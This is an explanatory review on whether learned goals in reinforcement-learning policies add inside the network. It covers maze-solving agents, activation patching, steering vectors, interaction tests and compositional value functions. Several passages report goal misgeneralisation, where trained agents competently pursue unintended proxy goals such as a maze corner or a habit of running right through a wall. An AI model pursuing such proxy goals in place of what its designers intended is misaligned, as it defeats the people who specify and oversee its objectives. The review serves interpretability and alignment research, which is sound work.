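# Do learned goals in reinforcement learning policies combine additively inside the network?

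## What it would mean for goals to add inside a network

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment where certain outcomes earn it points, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the behaviour that earned points more likely. The result is a *policy*, a neural network that turns an observation, such as a picture of a maze, into a probability for each available action.

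Designers train a policy by rewarding an outcome, not by programming a goal directly. The trained policy may pursue that outcome, something that happened to coincide with it during training, or some of both. For example, a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near one corner may later head for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others. One possible explanation is that each goal exerts a pull of a different strength, and the sum of the pulls determines the decision. If so, an engineer could weaken the pull towards the corner without changing the pull towards the cheese. Testing this explanation requires defining some terms, including "add".

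### Looking inside a policy

The network turns an image into an action through many layers of arithmetic. Each number it computes along the way for a particular input is an *activation*. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations laid out like the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations.

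The last layer gives a score, called a *logit*, to each of the mouse's five actions: up, right, down, left and stay put. To get probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Adding the same number to all five logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Let L be the logit of a step towards the cheese minus the logit of a step towards the corner. If the mouse takes one of these two steps, the probability that it steps towards the cheese is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). This is 50 per cent when L is 0 and about 95 per cent when L is 3.

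A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict some quantity, such as the column where the cheese is. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later parts of the network depend on it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's output changes.

*Patching* does so by replacing activations from one run of a model with activations from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of recording a language model's activations as it reads "The Louvre is in". The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites some activations with the recorded ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, those activations carried information about the landmark. Both prompts have the same language and grammar,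 so patching leaves that information unchanged. *Ablation* is cruder because it sets activations to zero or to their average, which disturbs everything they carried.

A *steering vector* is a difference between two sets of activations, which a researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations on later inputs. Mini and colleagues made one from a maze with and without its cheese, and another for the top-right corner. A steering vector can change behaviour without reproducing anything the network does on its own, especially if the vector is very large. One check is to rescale the vector to the size of the natural difference between two runs and see whether it still changes behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applies this check to language models.

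### Goals, defined by behaviour

None of these tools defines a goal. Goals are usually defined by a system's behaviour alone. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if it can be seen as performing the corresponding task well there. They state that this requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire for it. Here, "goal" similarly means an outcome that the policy competently steers towards across varied situations, with no claim about experience or intention.

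*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike training. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while its score fell. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was an ordinary breakdown because the agent no longer acted competently.

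Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) quantify the same distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compare two explanations for any path a policy takes. Either the path came from an *agent*, a policy that optimises some reward function, or it came from a *device*, a policy that optimises nothing in particular. They average the path's probability over many possible reward functions for the agent explanation, and over many possible devices for the device explanation. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting but the agent explanation still fits better.

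The comparison worked in a small gridworld. For a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, the negative log-probability of the path (lower is a better fit) was 14.1 when the policy was modelled as an agent and 30 when it was modelled as a device. For a policy that had memorised one route and then lost its way, it was 72 as an agent and 69 as a device. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In practice, researchers judge by watching the behaviour.

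### The maze agents

The mouse and cheese example comes from the same work, in which Langosco and colleagues modified a maze game from Procgen, a suite of games that generate new levels for each play. The cheese can be anywhere in the original game, but they kept it in the upper right corner throughout training and moved it to random places only for the test. The trained agent then ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

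Mini and colleagues also varied how closely the cheese's location was tied to the corner. They report training 15 networks, each with 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Network *n* trained only on mazes where the cheese sat on a random free square among the top-right *n* × *n* squares. Each network trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated mazes, using a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode, while reaching the corner alone earned nothing.

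As the training region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere. But they kept using location as a proxy for cheese until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because by then the corner was an unreliable guide to the cheese's location even during training.

Mini and colleagues mainly studied network 5. In some mazes it goes to the cheese, in others to the top right, and in a few it reaches neither. Experiments are most informative at what they call *decision squares*, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The mazes have no loops, so each destination has exactly one shortest path, and L is well defined at these squares.

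### Three claims in one phrase

"The goals add" can mean any of three things.

Goals adding inside a network can mean that they are *separately represented*, so someone could change either one inside the network without changing the other. Checking this requires looking for side effects as well as the intended effect. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) offers two measures for language models. The experiment slightly changes one internal feature, then records how consistent the effect on the output logits is across contexts and how far the change spreads to other features downstream.

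Adding goals can mean *additive weighing*, where the policy chooses as though it scored each option by summing the option's value under each goal. This is a claim about choices, so one can study it without looking inside the network. The mathematics of summed rewards is relevant to it.

Or it can mean that *edits* have additive effects, so that two changes made together do exactly what they do separately, summed.

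A network can have one of these properties without another. If it keeps cheese and corner in different channels, and a later layer passes on only the larger signal, the goals are represented separately but do not add. If everything after the edited layer is linear, the effects of any two edits add exactly on the logits, even if each edit disturbs both goals. A policy could also score every route by summing its cheese value and its corner value, then take the best route. This policy weighs the goals additively, but the effects of edits to those values need not add, because an edit changes the chosen route only if it makes a different route score highest.

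### The two-by-two test

Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates set out the test for additive effects in agricultural statistics in the 1930s. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) follows its history into medicine. One example is a trial in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Each patient received a clot-dissolving drug or a placebo, and also aspirin or a placebo, making four groups. The trial's investigators reported that the effects on deaths "appeared to be additive".

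For a policy, two edits take the place of the two drugs. The researcher runs the network four times on the same maze with the mouse on the same square: with neither edit, with each edit alone, and with both. The *interaction* is

I = L(both) − L(first) − L(second) + L(neither).

Regrouped, I equals [L(both) − L(second)] minus [L(first) − L(neither)], which is the effect of the first edit when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. If I is zero, each edit has the same effect whether or not the other is present. Yates halved this quantity for statistical convenience, as Walwyn and colleagues explain, so published interactions can differ by a factor of two solely because of this convention.

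The same subtraction extends to more than two changes. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies it to language models that face three demands at once (a format, a persona and a degree of urgency). It subtracts the baseline plus the three separate effects from the actual result. The remainder mixes any interaction between two of the demands with any that needs all three. Testing edits in pairs avoids this mixing.

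Here is an invented case in which everything adds.

| Edits made | L | Probability of the cheese step |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.731 |
| First only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.500 |
| Both | −2 | 0.119 |

The first edit lowers the logit by 2 and the second lowers it by 1. Together they lower it by 3, so I = −2 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 0.

On the probability scale, the first edit lowers the probability by 0.462 and the second by 0.231. Subtracting both from 0.731 gives a prediction of 0.038, but the actual figure is 0.119. The difference of 0.081 is an interaction that comes entirely from the choice of scale. Other starting points can give impossible predictions. If L begins at 0 and each edit lowers it by 2, adding the changes in probability gives a probability of minus 0.26 that the mouse will take the cheese step.

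"Additive" only has meaning on a specified scale. Heimersheim and Nanda argue for using logit differences. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each component adds its output to a running total, and the logits are close to a linear function of that total. A component can therefore easily add 1 to a logit difference, but it can't easily add 20 percentage points to a probability, because the size of that change depends on the starting probability. They estimate that the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

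The choice between probabilities and logit differences can affect the results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda patched a language model as it recalled facts and scored the results with both. A ratio measuring how much the last token of the subject's name mattered was 4.33 on probabilities and 1.22 on logit differences.

The argument for logits applies only partly to the maze networks. These networks also add the outputs of some layers to a running total, but an edit made halfway through passes through several nonlinear steps before it reaches the logits. Logits are the best scale available for these networks, but effects are not guaranteed to add on that scale.

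The logit difference L can also mislead, because an edit that merely damages the network tends to push all the logits together and so drives L towards zero. Suppose L starts at 3 and either of two destructive edits brings it to 0. Making both edits also leaves it at 0, so the interaction I is 3, which reflects damage rather than how goals combine. Researchers therefore have to check that the edited mouse can still find its way around. They also need to compute I separately for each maze, because an interaction of +2 in half the mazes and −2 in the other half averages to zero.

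If an edit raises L when made alone but lowers it when the other edit is present, the interaction can't be an artifact of the scale, because no rescaling of L that preserves the order of its values will make the two effects add.

### Saturation and nonlinear layers

A response *saturates* when pushing its input further barely changes it, as happens to probabilities near 0 and 1. Moving L from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the cheese step by 46 percentage points, while moving L from 4 to 6 raises it by about 1.5. Measuring in logits avoids this problem because the saturation arises only in the network's final step, which converts logits to probabilities.

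Saturation can also happen earlier in the network, and then changing the output scale may not help. The maze networks contain many *rectifiers*, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose a rectifier has an input of 1 and its output is added directly to L. Two edits each lower the input by 1. Either edit alone reduces the output to 0. Both together reduce the input to −1, but the output is still 0. The pair lowers L by 1, the same amount as either edit alone, so I = 1.

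If the input had been 10, the same edits would have added perfectly, because the rectifier would have stayed in its linear range. More generally, where a network's response is smooth, making both edits ten times smaller shrinks their separate effects about tenfold and their interaction about a hundredfold, so almost any network looks additive under small enough edits. A zero interaction is informative only if the edits are large enough to change what the policy does.

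Logic-like arrangements depart further from additivity, and Heimersheim and Nanda discuss two of them. In an AND circuit, the output needs both components, so ablating either one removes it and ablating the other as well changes nothing. If the output is worth 1, I = +1. In an OR circuit, either component is enough, so ablating one has no visible effect, ablating both removes the output, and I = −1.

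Real networks contain softened versions of the OR circuit, in which a backup component partly compensates when the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. A researcher who ablated only the main component would see about 30 per cent of its contribution disappear and could badly underrate it. Patching one component at a time can therefore miss half of a circuit, and which half depends on whether the researcher starts from the intact run or the corrupted one. The two-by-two test doesn't depend on the starting run, because swapping the labels "edited" and "unedited" on both components leaves I unchanged.

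### Four ways to build the mouse

Behaviour that looks like the pursuit of two goals could come from different mechanisms. Suppose one edit weakens the cheese goal and another strengthens the corner goal. The table gives invented values of L for some of the possible mechanisms.

| Design | Neither edit | Weaken cheese | Strengthen corner | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed influences | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
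| Search with one target | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 6 |
| Gated goals, cheese well ahead | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gated goals, close to the switch | 3 | −2 | 3 | −3 | −1 |

The idea of separate influences comes mostly from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it and leaves behind context-activated influences on later decisions. The LessWrong page *Shard Theory* extends the idea to artificial networks and defines shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations". If the mouse has a cheese shard and a corner shard, and both feed into the logits by simple addition, each edit should have the same effect on the logits whether or not the other is present.

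Simple addition is a more specific claim than shard theory itself makes, though. The theory already allows a shard to be inactive in some mazes, because activation depends on context, and neither description requires shards to sum on any particular scale. A large interaction would count against the additive version without refuting the looser one.

John Wentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes a very different kind of network, one containing a general search process that works out how to reach whatever target it is given. An engineer finds where the network stores the target and writes in a new one, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search. A mouse built like this should go competently to any square specified as its target. Edits to the target should overwrite each other instead of adding, so once one edit has replaced the cheese with the corner,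 the other should have no further effect.

Critics in the discussion under Wentworth's post doubted that training would produce such a tidy structure, because efficient search relies on shortcuts that tend to suit one goal. Their example was the chess engine Stockfish. If its goal were changed from winning to maximising its number of pawns, its rules of thumb for spotting a winning move and its stored endgames would no longer help. Others replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance ignores the walls but gives a rough guide to any destination. If the mouse's shortcuts are specific to its goals, it should navigate worse to a target that someone writes into the network than to the targets it had in training.

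*Gating* means that one signal switches another on or off. A mouse with gated goals would store both goals but act on one at a time, perhaps going to the cheese when it is near and to the corner otherwise. Sometimes designers want this. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the best policy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once the monsters are gone. Agents trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, learned the switch imperfectly and kept collecting too many shields after the monsters had disappeared.

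Under gating, editing the idle goal has no effect, so the interaction in the table is zero when the cheese goal is much stronger. The interaction appears only near the switching point, where weakening the cheese goal switches control to the corner goal and the other edit then has an effect. Researchers who tested only mazes where one goal clearly dominated could easily report that the goals add.

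Finally, there may be no stored goal. The mouse could have many local reactions, such as "opening above, go up" or "yellow patch close by on the left, go left", which together take it to the cheese or the corner often enough to meet the behavioural definition. Langosco and colleagues report a related result from CoinRun, a game in which the coin always lay against the wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times that it got there. This fits a habit of moving right at least as well as it fits a goal of reaching a particular place.

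Reflexes can also add in the logits, so a zero interaction does not distinguish a sum of goals from a sum of reflexes. The two should differ in the range of situations in which an edit changes behavior. Weakening a stored cheese goal should make the mouse less drawn to cheese wherever the cheese is and whatever the walls look like, while weakening a reflex should matter only where its triggering pattern appears.

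## What the mathematics of reward says about adding goals

Although theory alone can't settle which of these designs training produces, we can work out whether the choices of a policy that earns as much reward as possible look like a sum of goals. The answer depends largely on whether the agent still has decisions to make after the current one.

### Values add while the policy stays fixed

The *value* of an action, usually written Q, is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1.

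Suppose the reward has two parts, one for goal A and one for goal B, and hold the policy fixed. The policy and the environment then determine how likely each possible future is, and the rewards have no effect on those probabilities. In every future the total reward is the A part plus the B part, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. So

Q(A and B) = Q(A) + Q(B)

for every action in every state, however complicated the policy. Doubling the reward for B doubles Q(B) and leaves Q(A) alone.

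### Optimal values do not add

Training, however, changes the policy in search of the best one, which depends on the reward. As Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016) explain in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, the equation for optimal values takes a maximum over the available actions at every step, and a maximum is not linear. In general, there is no simple way to get the optimal value for the sum of two rewards from their separate optimal values, so one has to solve the combined problem from scratch.

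A small invented example shows the failure. Action *a* leads to a choice between 1 unit of reward for goal A and 1 unit for goal B. Action *b* gives 0.6 units for each goal and ends the episode.

| Action | Best value for A alone | Best value for B alone | Sum | True best value for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *b* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An agent that chose actions by the sum would take *a* and earn 1, when it could have earned 1.2. The sum includes both units that lie beyond *a*, although the agent can collect only one of them. The sum of the separate optimal values is never less than the true combined value, because no policy does better on A than the best policy for A, and the same holds for B.

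The two-by-two test switches each reward on or off and measures L, the value of *a* minus the value of *b*. L is 0 with neither reward, 0.4 with either A or B alone, and −0.2 with both, so the interaction is −0.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = −1. Switching on A raises L when B is off and lowers it when B is on, and no change of scale can remove this reversal. An agent that chooses perfectly between two separate rewards can therefore fail the test for addition. So an interaction inside a trained network does not by itself show that the network has mixed its goals together or learned them badly.

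There is no interaction when the changes don't alter the later choice. If A's unit is worth 1 and B's is worth 0.5, raising both by 0.1 still leaves A as the better prize after *a*, so the effects of the two changes add exactly.

### Reusing old policies for a new mix of goals

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) turned the fixed-policy result into a method in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features. In their example, an animal's environment stays the same and only the weights on food and water change as the animal gets hungry or thirsty.

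An action's *successor features* under a policy are the expected discounted totals of each feature after the agent takes that action and then follows the policy. The action's value is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight. Changing the weights doesn't require re-evaluating the policy, because the totals stay the same.

In the two-action case, the features are the units of A and the units of B. Suppose the agent has already learned the best policy for each goal alone. After *a*, the policy for A collects (1, 0) and the policy for B collects (0, 1). After *b*, both collect (0.6, 0.6). If each goal has a weight of 1, the value of *a* is 1 and the value of *b* is 1.2 under either policy.

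*Generalised policy improvement* then scores each action by the highest value it has under any stored policy, and takes the action with the highest score. It correctly picks *b*, even though each stored policy would have picked *a* for its own goal. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy. If the value estimates are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.9.

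The method is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Suppose *b* now also leads to a choice between 0.6 of each goal, 0.7 of A only, and 0.7 of B only. The stored policy for A would take the 0.7 of A, and the policy for B would take the 0.7 of B. Under either policy, *b* is now worth 0.7 and *a* is worth 1, so the method picks *a*. The agent misses the total of 1.2 it could get by taking 0.6 of each goal, because neither stored policy takes that option and the successor features record only what those policies collect.

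A network organised like this would represent its goals separately, because changing B's weight would not change A's contribution to any stored value. But its choices might not be additive, because the last step takes a maximum over policies.

### Averaging the values of randomised policies

Much of the work on combining goals uses *entropy-regularised* reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for spreading its probability over several actions. A temperature, α, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy takes each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's value. This is the formula that turns logits into probabilities, with Q/α as the logits. Adding two value functions therefore adds the logits of two policies, which is equivalent to multiplying their action probabilities and rescaling. The resulting policy favours actions that are reasonably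 probable under both.

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, averaged the optimal value functions of separately trained policies and asked how far the result could be from the optimal values for the averaged reward. The average is never too low, and it is too high by at most C, where C solves

C(*s*, *a*) = γ × the expected value, over next states *s*′, of [D(*s*′) + the largest C(*s*′, *a*′)].

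D measures how much the two policies disagree in a state. It equals −2 log Σ √(*pq*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities the two policies give to an action and the sum runs over all actions. It is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if they never take the same action. C thus adds up future disagreement along the path with the most disagreement. A companion theorem gives an upper bound on how much reward an agent loses by acting on the average. Haarnoja and colleagues think this bound is probably quite loose. They also point out that D is infinite for deterministic policies unless they are identical, which in theory makes such policies poor candidates for combination.

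In a simulation, one policy learned to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position and another learned to push it to a given vertical position. Averaging their value functions gave a combined policy for pushing the cylinder to a point on the table. For three such points, the entropy-regularised combined policies missed by 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 on average, while policies trained directly on the combined task missed by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18. A deterministic method also combined reasonably well, despite its infinite bound. On a real robot arm, a policy for stacking Lego blocks hit an obstacle every time and completed the stack in three of ten attempts. An obstacle-avoiding policy never completed it. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks all ten times.

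Goals for horizontal and vertical position are compatible. If a policy is rewarded only for horizontal position, its reward doesn't depend on vertical position, so averaging does little harm. The cheese and corner goals are harder to combine because they require different steps at a decision square.

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) showed in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* that the true optimal value is the weighted average of the separate values minus a correction, which depends on how much the two policies will disagree in future. The two-action case illustrates this with a temperature of 0.1, no discounting, and the two rewards averaged, which halves the combined payoffs. Under the average of the separate value functions, *a* is worth 1.000 and *b* is worth 0.600, so the policy takes *a* 98 per cent of the time. The correction lowers the value of *a* by 0.431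 to the true value of 0.569: 0.5 for either unit, plus a bonus of 0.069 for choosing at random between them. Nothing remains to decide after *b*, so *b* needs no correction, and the corrected policy takes *b* about 58 per cent of the time.

Hunt and colleagues tested harder versions of the same dilemma, which they call "tricky" tasks. One location gave a reward of 1 for the first goal and nothing for the second, another did the reverse, and a third gave 0.75 for both. With a simple simulated moving point, plain averaging and generalised policy improvement both failed to head for the third location, while the corrected method found it. With a simulated four-legged "ant", generalised policy improvement and the corrected method nearly always reached it, but averaging did not. In a grid with one goal to the left and the other to the right, the averaged policy did not settle on either direction.

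The correction depends jointly on both policies and on the weights given to their goals, so an agent has to learn it for each pair, and estimating it gets much harder with three or more goals. In effect, the exact value includes a term that comes from combining the goals rather than from either one alone.

### Reaching either of two goals

Addition works exactly in some control problems, but on an exponential scale. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) studies systems that drift by themselves, where a controller incurs a cost for changing the drift. Let *v* be the lowest expected cost from a state and let *z* = e^(−v), which Todorov calls the state's desirability. *z* obeys a linear equation, so if two tasks share the same drift and running costs and differ only in their final costs, a weighted sum of their desirabilities solves a third task exactly. Saxe and colleagues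 used this property to blend a simulated two-jointed arm's solutions for reaching single points into an optimal solution for reaching anywhere in a rectangle.

The third task, however, is to reach one goal *or* the other. Its final cost is −log(*w*₁e^(−f₁) + *w*₂e^(−f₂)), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the original final costs and the *w*s are weights, and this is close to the smaller of the two original costs. Suppose that from the current state the cost is 2 for one goal and 10 for the other, and both weights are 1. The combined cost is 1.9997, so the more distant goal has almost no effect on it.

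The combined controller is a mixture of the two original controllers, each weighted by *w* times its desirability in the current state. With costs of 2 and 10, the controller for the nearer goal gets 99.97 per cent of the weight, so the behaviour looks like gating even though the exponentiated values add exactly. When Todorov mixed controllers for two well-separated arm targets, the hand went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if it was knocked off course.

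In one special case, the optimal values themselves add, without the exponential. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) covers a family of such problems with an adjustable parameter. At one setting of that parameter, if a final cost is a weighted sum of other final costs, its optimal value is the same weighted sum of their optimal values. The equation at that setting reduces to a plain average over the system's uncontrolled movements. It no longer contains a maximum, so this result is closely related to the fixed-policy result.

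*Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2019) extended exact "or" combination to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, including agents that learn from video game images. The proof requires that actions have predictable results and that tasks differ only in the rewards at their end points. As the temperature falls to zero, the formula reduces to the larger of the two values, and the weights no longer matter.

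They also show that taking the larger value can lead to the wrong choice when results are random. Suppose an agent must reach either a purple goal or a blue goal and has three actions. The first reaches purple with probability 0.8 and blue with probability 0.1, the second has these probabilities swapped, and the third reaches each with probability 0.5. The larger of each action's two probabilities is 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 respectively, so the agent picks one of the first two and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, even though the third would succeed every time.

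Adding the values would have given 0.9, 0.9 and 1, which leads to the right choice. Addition works here because the agent makes only one decision, so nothing remains to maximise over afterwards, and because the goals don't overlap, so the chance of reaching either is the sum of their separate chances. In the earlier two-action case, addition was the method that failed. The right rule for combining goals therefore depends on the structure of the environment as well as on the goals.

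### Goals as sets

*A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) defines "or", "and" and "not" for tasks that give each end point either a high or a low reward. "Or" takes the higher of two rewards at each end point, "and" takes the lower, and "not" swaps high and low. Averaging the rewards is a poor substitute for "and". If one task rewards the left side of a room and another rewards the bottom, the average still gives some reward to the top left, which satisfies only one of them.

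Ordinary value functions hold too little information for this because they reflect only the best goal from each state. If two tasks share a distant goal, but each also has a nearer one of its own, neither value function records how to reach the shared goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train an extended value function, which stores a separate value for heading to each possible goal and heavily penalises ending up at any other. They prove that applying the same logical operations to these functions gives the optimal solution to the combined task without further learning. With four rooms, two base tasks ("top" and "left") are enough to express all 16 possible sets of rooms.

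In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) show that this method trains more functions than it needs. The value of heading for a goal is the reward collected on the way, which is the same in every task, plus the reward on arrival, which is either high or low. The agent therefore needs only two trained functions, one for a task where every goal is wanted and one for a task where none is. For any other task, it takes the values for wanted goals from the first function and the values for unwanted goals from the second. With 16 goals, the original method trains six functions. In grid worlds of 4, 8 and 16 goals, the two-function version reached optimal behaviour sooner, and the extra functions did not improve final performance.

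The goals here are represented about as separately as they could be, since making a goal wanted changes only that goal's part of the function. But the effects on behaviour do not add, because the agent acts on whichever goal has the highest value. Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching a wanted goal gives 2. A wanted goal three steps away is worth 1.7, and one eight steps away is worth 1.2. The agent heads for the near goal whether or not the far one is wanted.

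This arrangement can also fail when transitions are random. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in some such environments, every non-empty set of wanted goals has its own best action. With 16 goals, that means 65,535 different best actions, far too many to assemble from a small store of per-goal solutions. That is a worst case, and when they made the agent's moves slip at random in the 16-goal grid, both methods stayed close to the optimum while slips were rare but fell further behind as slips became common. Nangue Tasse and colleagues had likewise found that violating their own assumptions often did little harm.

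### Agents built to add

Designers can also build addition into an agent. Many rewards are already sums. In a spacecraft-landing game, for example, the agent gains reward for landing successfully and staying upright, and loses it for crashing and using the engines. Many training algorithms use an *actor* network, which is the policy, and a *critic* network, which estimates values. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) gave the critic one output for each part of the reward and trained the actor on the weighted sum of the outputs. This sum is valid because the critic evaluates the current policy, which is fixed at any given moment.

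They compared several versions with the standard algorithm in eight simulated environments. A straightforward version did clearly worse. To match the standard algorithm, they had to change how the critic guards against overestimates, and the best version overall also used a technique for handling conflicts in training the different outputs. Learning the parts separately is evidently harder than learning the total, even when the designer supplies the parts.

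The separate outputs also make it possible to estimate each part's *influence*, meaning how much the action would change if that part were dropped from the sum. A part can have a large value but almost no influence if its value is about the same for every action. Influence also varies with the situation. In one run of a simulated two-legged walker, the reward for moving forward had the most influence except at two points, one of them when the walker was about to fall into a pit and the penalty for falling mattered most. So even when the critic's values add perfectly, behaviour can depend mainly on one part of the reward at a time. The addition also happens only in the critic. The actor is an ordinary network, and the design doesn't require it to keep the parts of the reward separate.

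*Plan Arithmetic* (Devin, Geng and colleagues, 2019) builds addition into the policy's input. Its agents learn from demonstrations, which a network encodes as *compositional plan vectors*. The policy receives the vector for the whole demonstration minus the vector for what the agent has done so far. For example, if the task is to take a red cube out of a box and put a yellow one in, the difference should represent "put the yellow cube in" once the red cube is out. The subtraction pushes the vectors to behave like sums of the steps they represent, without anyone labeling the subtasks.

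Adding the vectors for two tasks then produces an instruction to do both. Devin and colleagues tested this in a crafting world inspired by Minecraft and in simulated picking and placing, and the agents could carry out sequences with twice as many skills as any they had seen in training. A sum doesn't encode order, so the policy has to infer which step comes first when order matters. Adding the vectors also doesn't guarantee that the network responds to them additively. Moreover, an agent can complete these tasks one after another, which is easier than choosing between conflicting goals.

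A more recent design multiplies as well as adds. Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, trained a simulated ant to walk in eight directions. The ant's action is a sum of basic action patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the goal, and the same coefficients weight the parts of its value function. The ant could walk in new directions between the trained ones without more training. The network was designed for clean control, and adjusting the coefficients by hand did steer the ant predictably, but it also changed the ant's speed, which had never been a training objective.

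### What ordinary training asks for

The maze networks had none of this built in. Ordinary training supplies one total reward. A critic could compute that total as a sum of separate parts, but training doesn't favor doing so. A policy's logits also don't have to equal values, unless the policy is optimal under an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, any logits that make the right action nearly certain do equally well, and training puts almost no constraint on how the network computes them.

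Training rewards choosing well, which in a maze can look much more like gating than like a sum. Suppose a mouse could earn reward at either the cheese or the corner, and the episode ended at whichever it reached first. From a decision square, let going straight to the cheese be worth 5 and going straight to the corner be worth 4, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. A step towards the corner is then worth 0.99² × 5, or about 4.9, because the mouse can turn round and still get the cheese, having lost only two steps. Lowering the corner's value from 4 to 2 changes neither step's value. The two goals would add only while their values were within about 2 per cent of each other. If the mouse could not turn round, the difference in value between the two steps would be the cheese's value minus the corner's, and the goals would add whatever their values.

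The theory fits the trained networks even less closely, because going to the corner earned them reward only when it also led to the cheese. A network that adds the two goals, one that switches between them and one that entangles them would behave differently only on mazes where the goals conflict. Where the goals agree, all three can earn the same reward, so reward alone does little to favor one over another during training.

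## Evidence from the choices agents make between goals

One way to look for differences between these designs is to stage many conflicts between goals and count the outcomes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes, then tested each agent on 276 different pairs of objects.

Coloured shapes are useful for testing whether goals add because each object has two features. An agent trained to reach red crosses may learn to approach red things, to approach crosses, or both. If it has learned both and the goals add, its pull towards a red cross should be the sum of its pull towards red and its pull towards crosses.

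### Training on coloured shapes

The agents move around mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Reaching the goal object earns 1 point and ends the episode, and each step before that subtracts 0.1. The goal is a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on a second goal, with one copy for each of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 two-stage agents. The remaining 190 agents came from a wider set of training schedules that included distractors, which are objects that earn no points.

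The tests used 24 objects, including some with a colour (green) or a shape (circle or hollow diamond) that no training goal had. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair of objects. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. No agent had to choose between two rewarded objects in training, so having consistent preferences would not have increased its reward.

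### One score per object

The simplest description of consistent preferences gives each object a score. The probability that the agent chooses one object over another is then calculated from the difference between their scores, using the same formula that turns the logit difference L into a probability. This implies that odds multiply, so an agent that chooses A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, should choose A over C at 6 to 1. For 24 objects, 24 scores replace 276 separate probabilities, one for each pair.

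Brown and Young used the Elo method, which ranks chess players, to fit scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predict the remaining quarter. For 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. This figure excludes pairs in which the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points.

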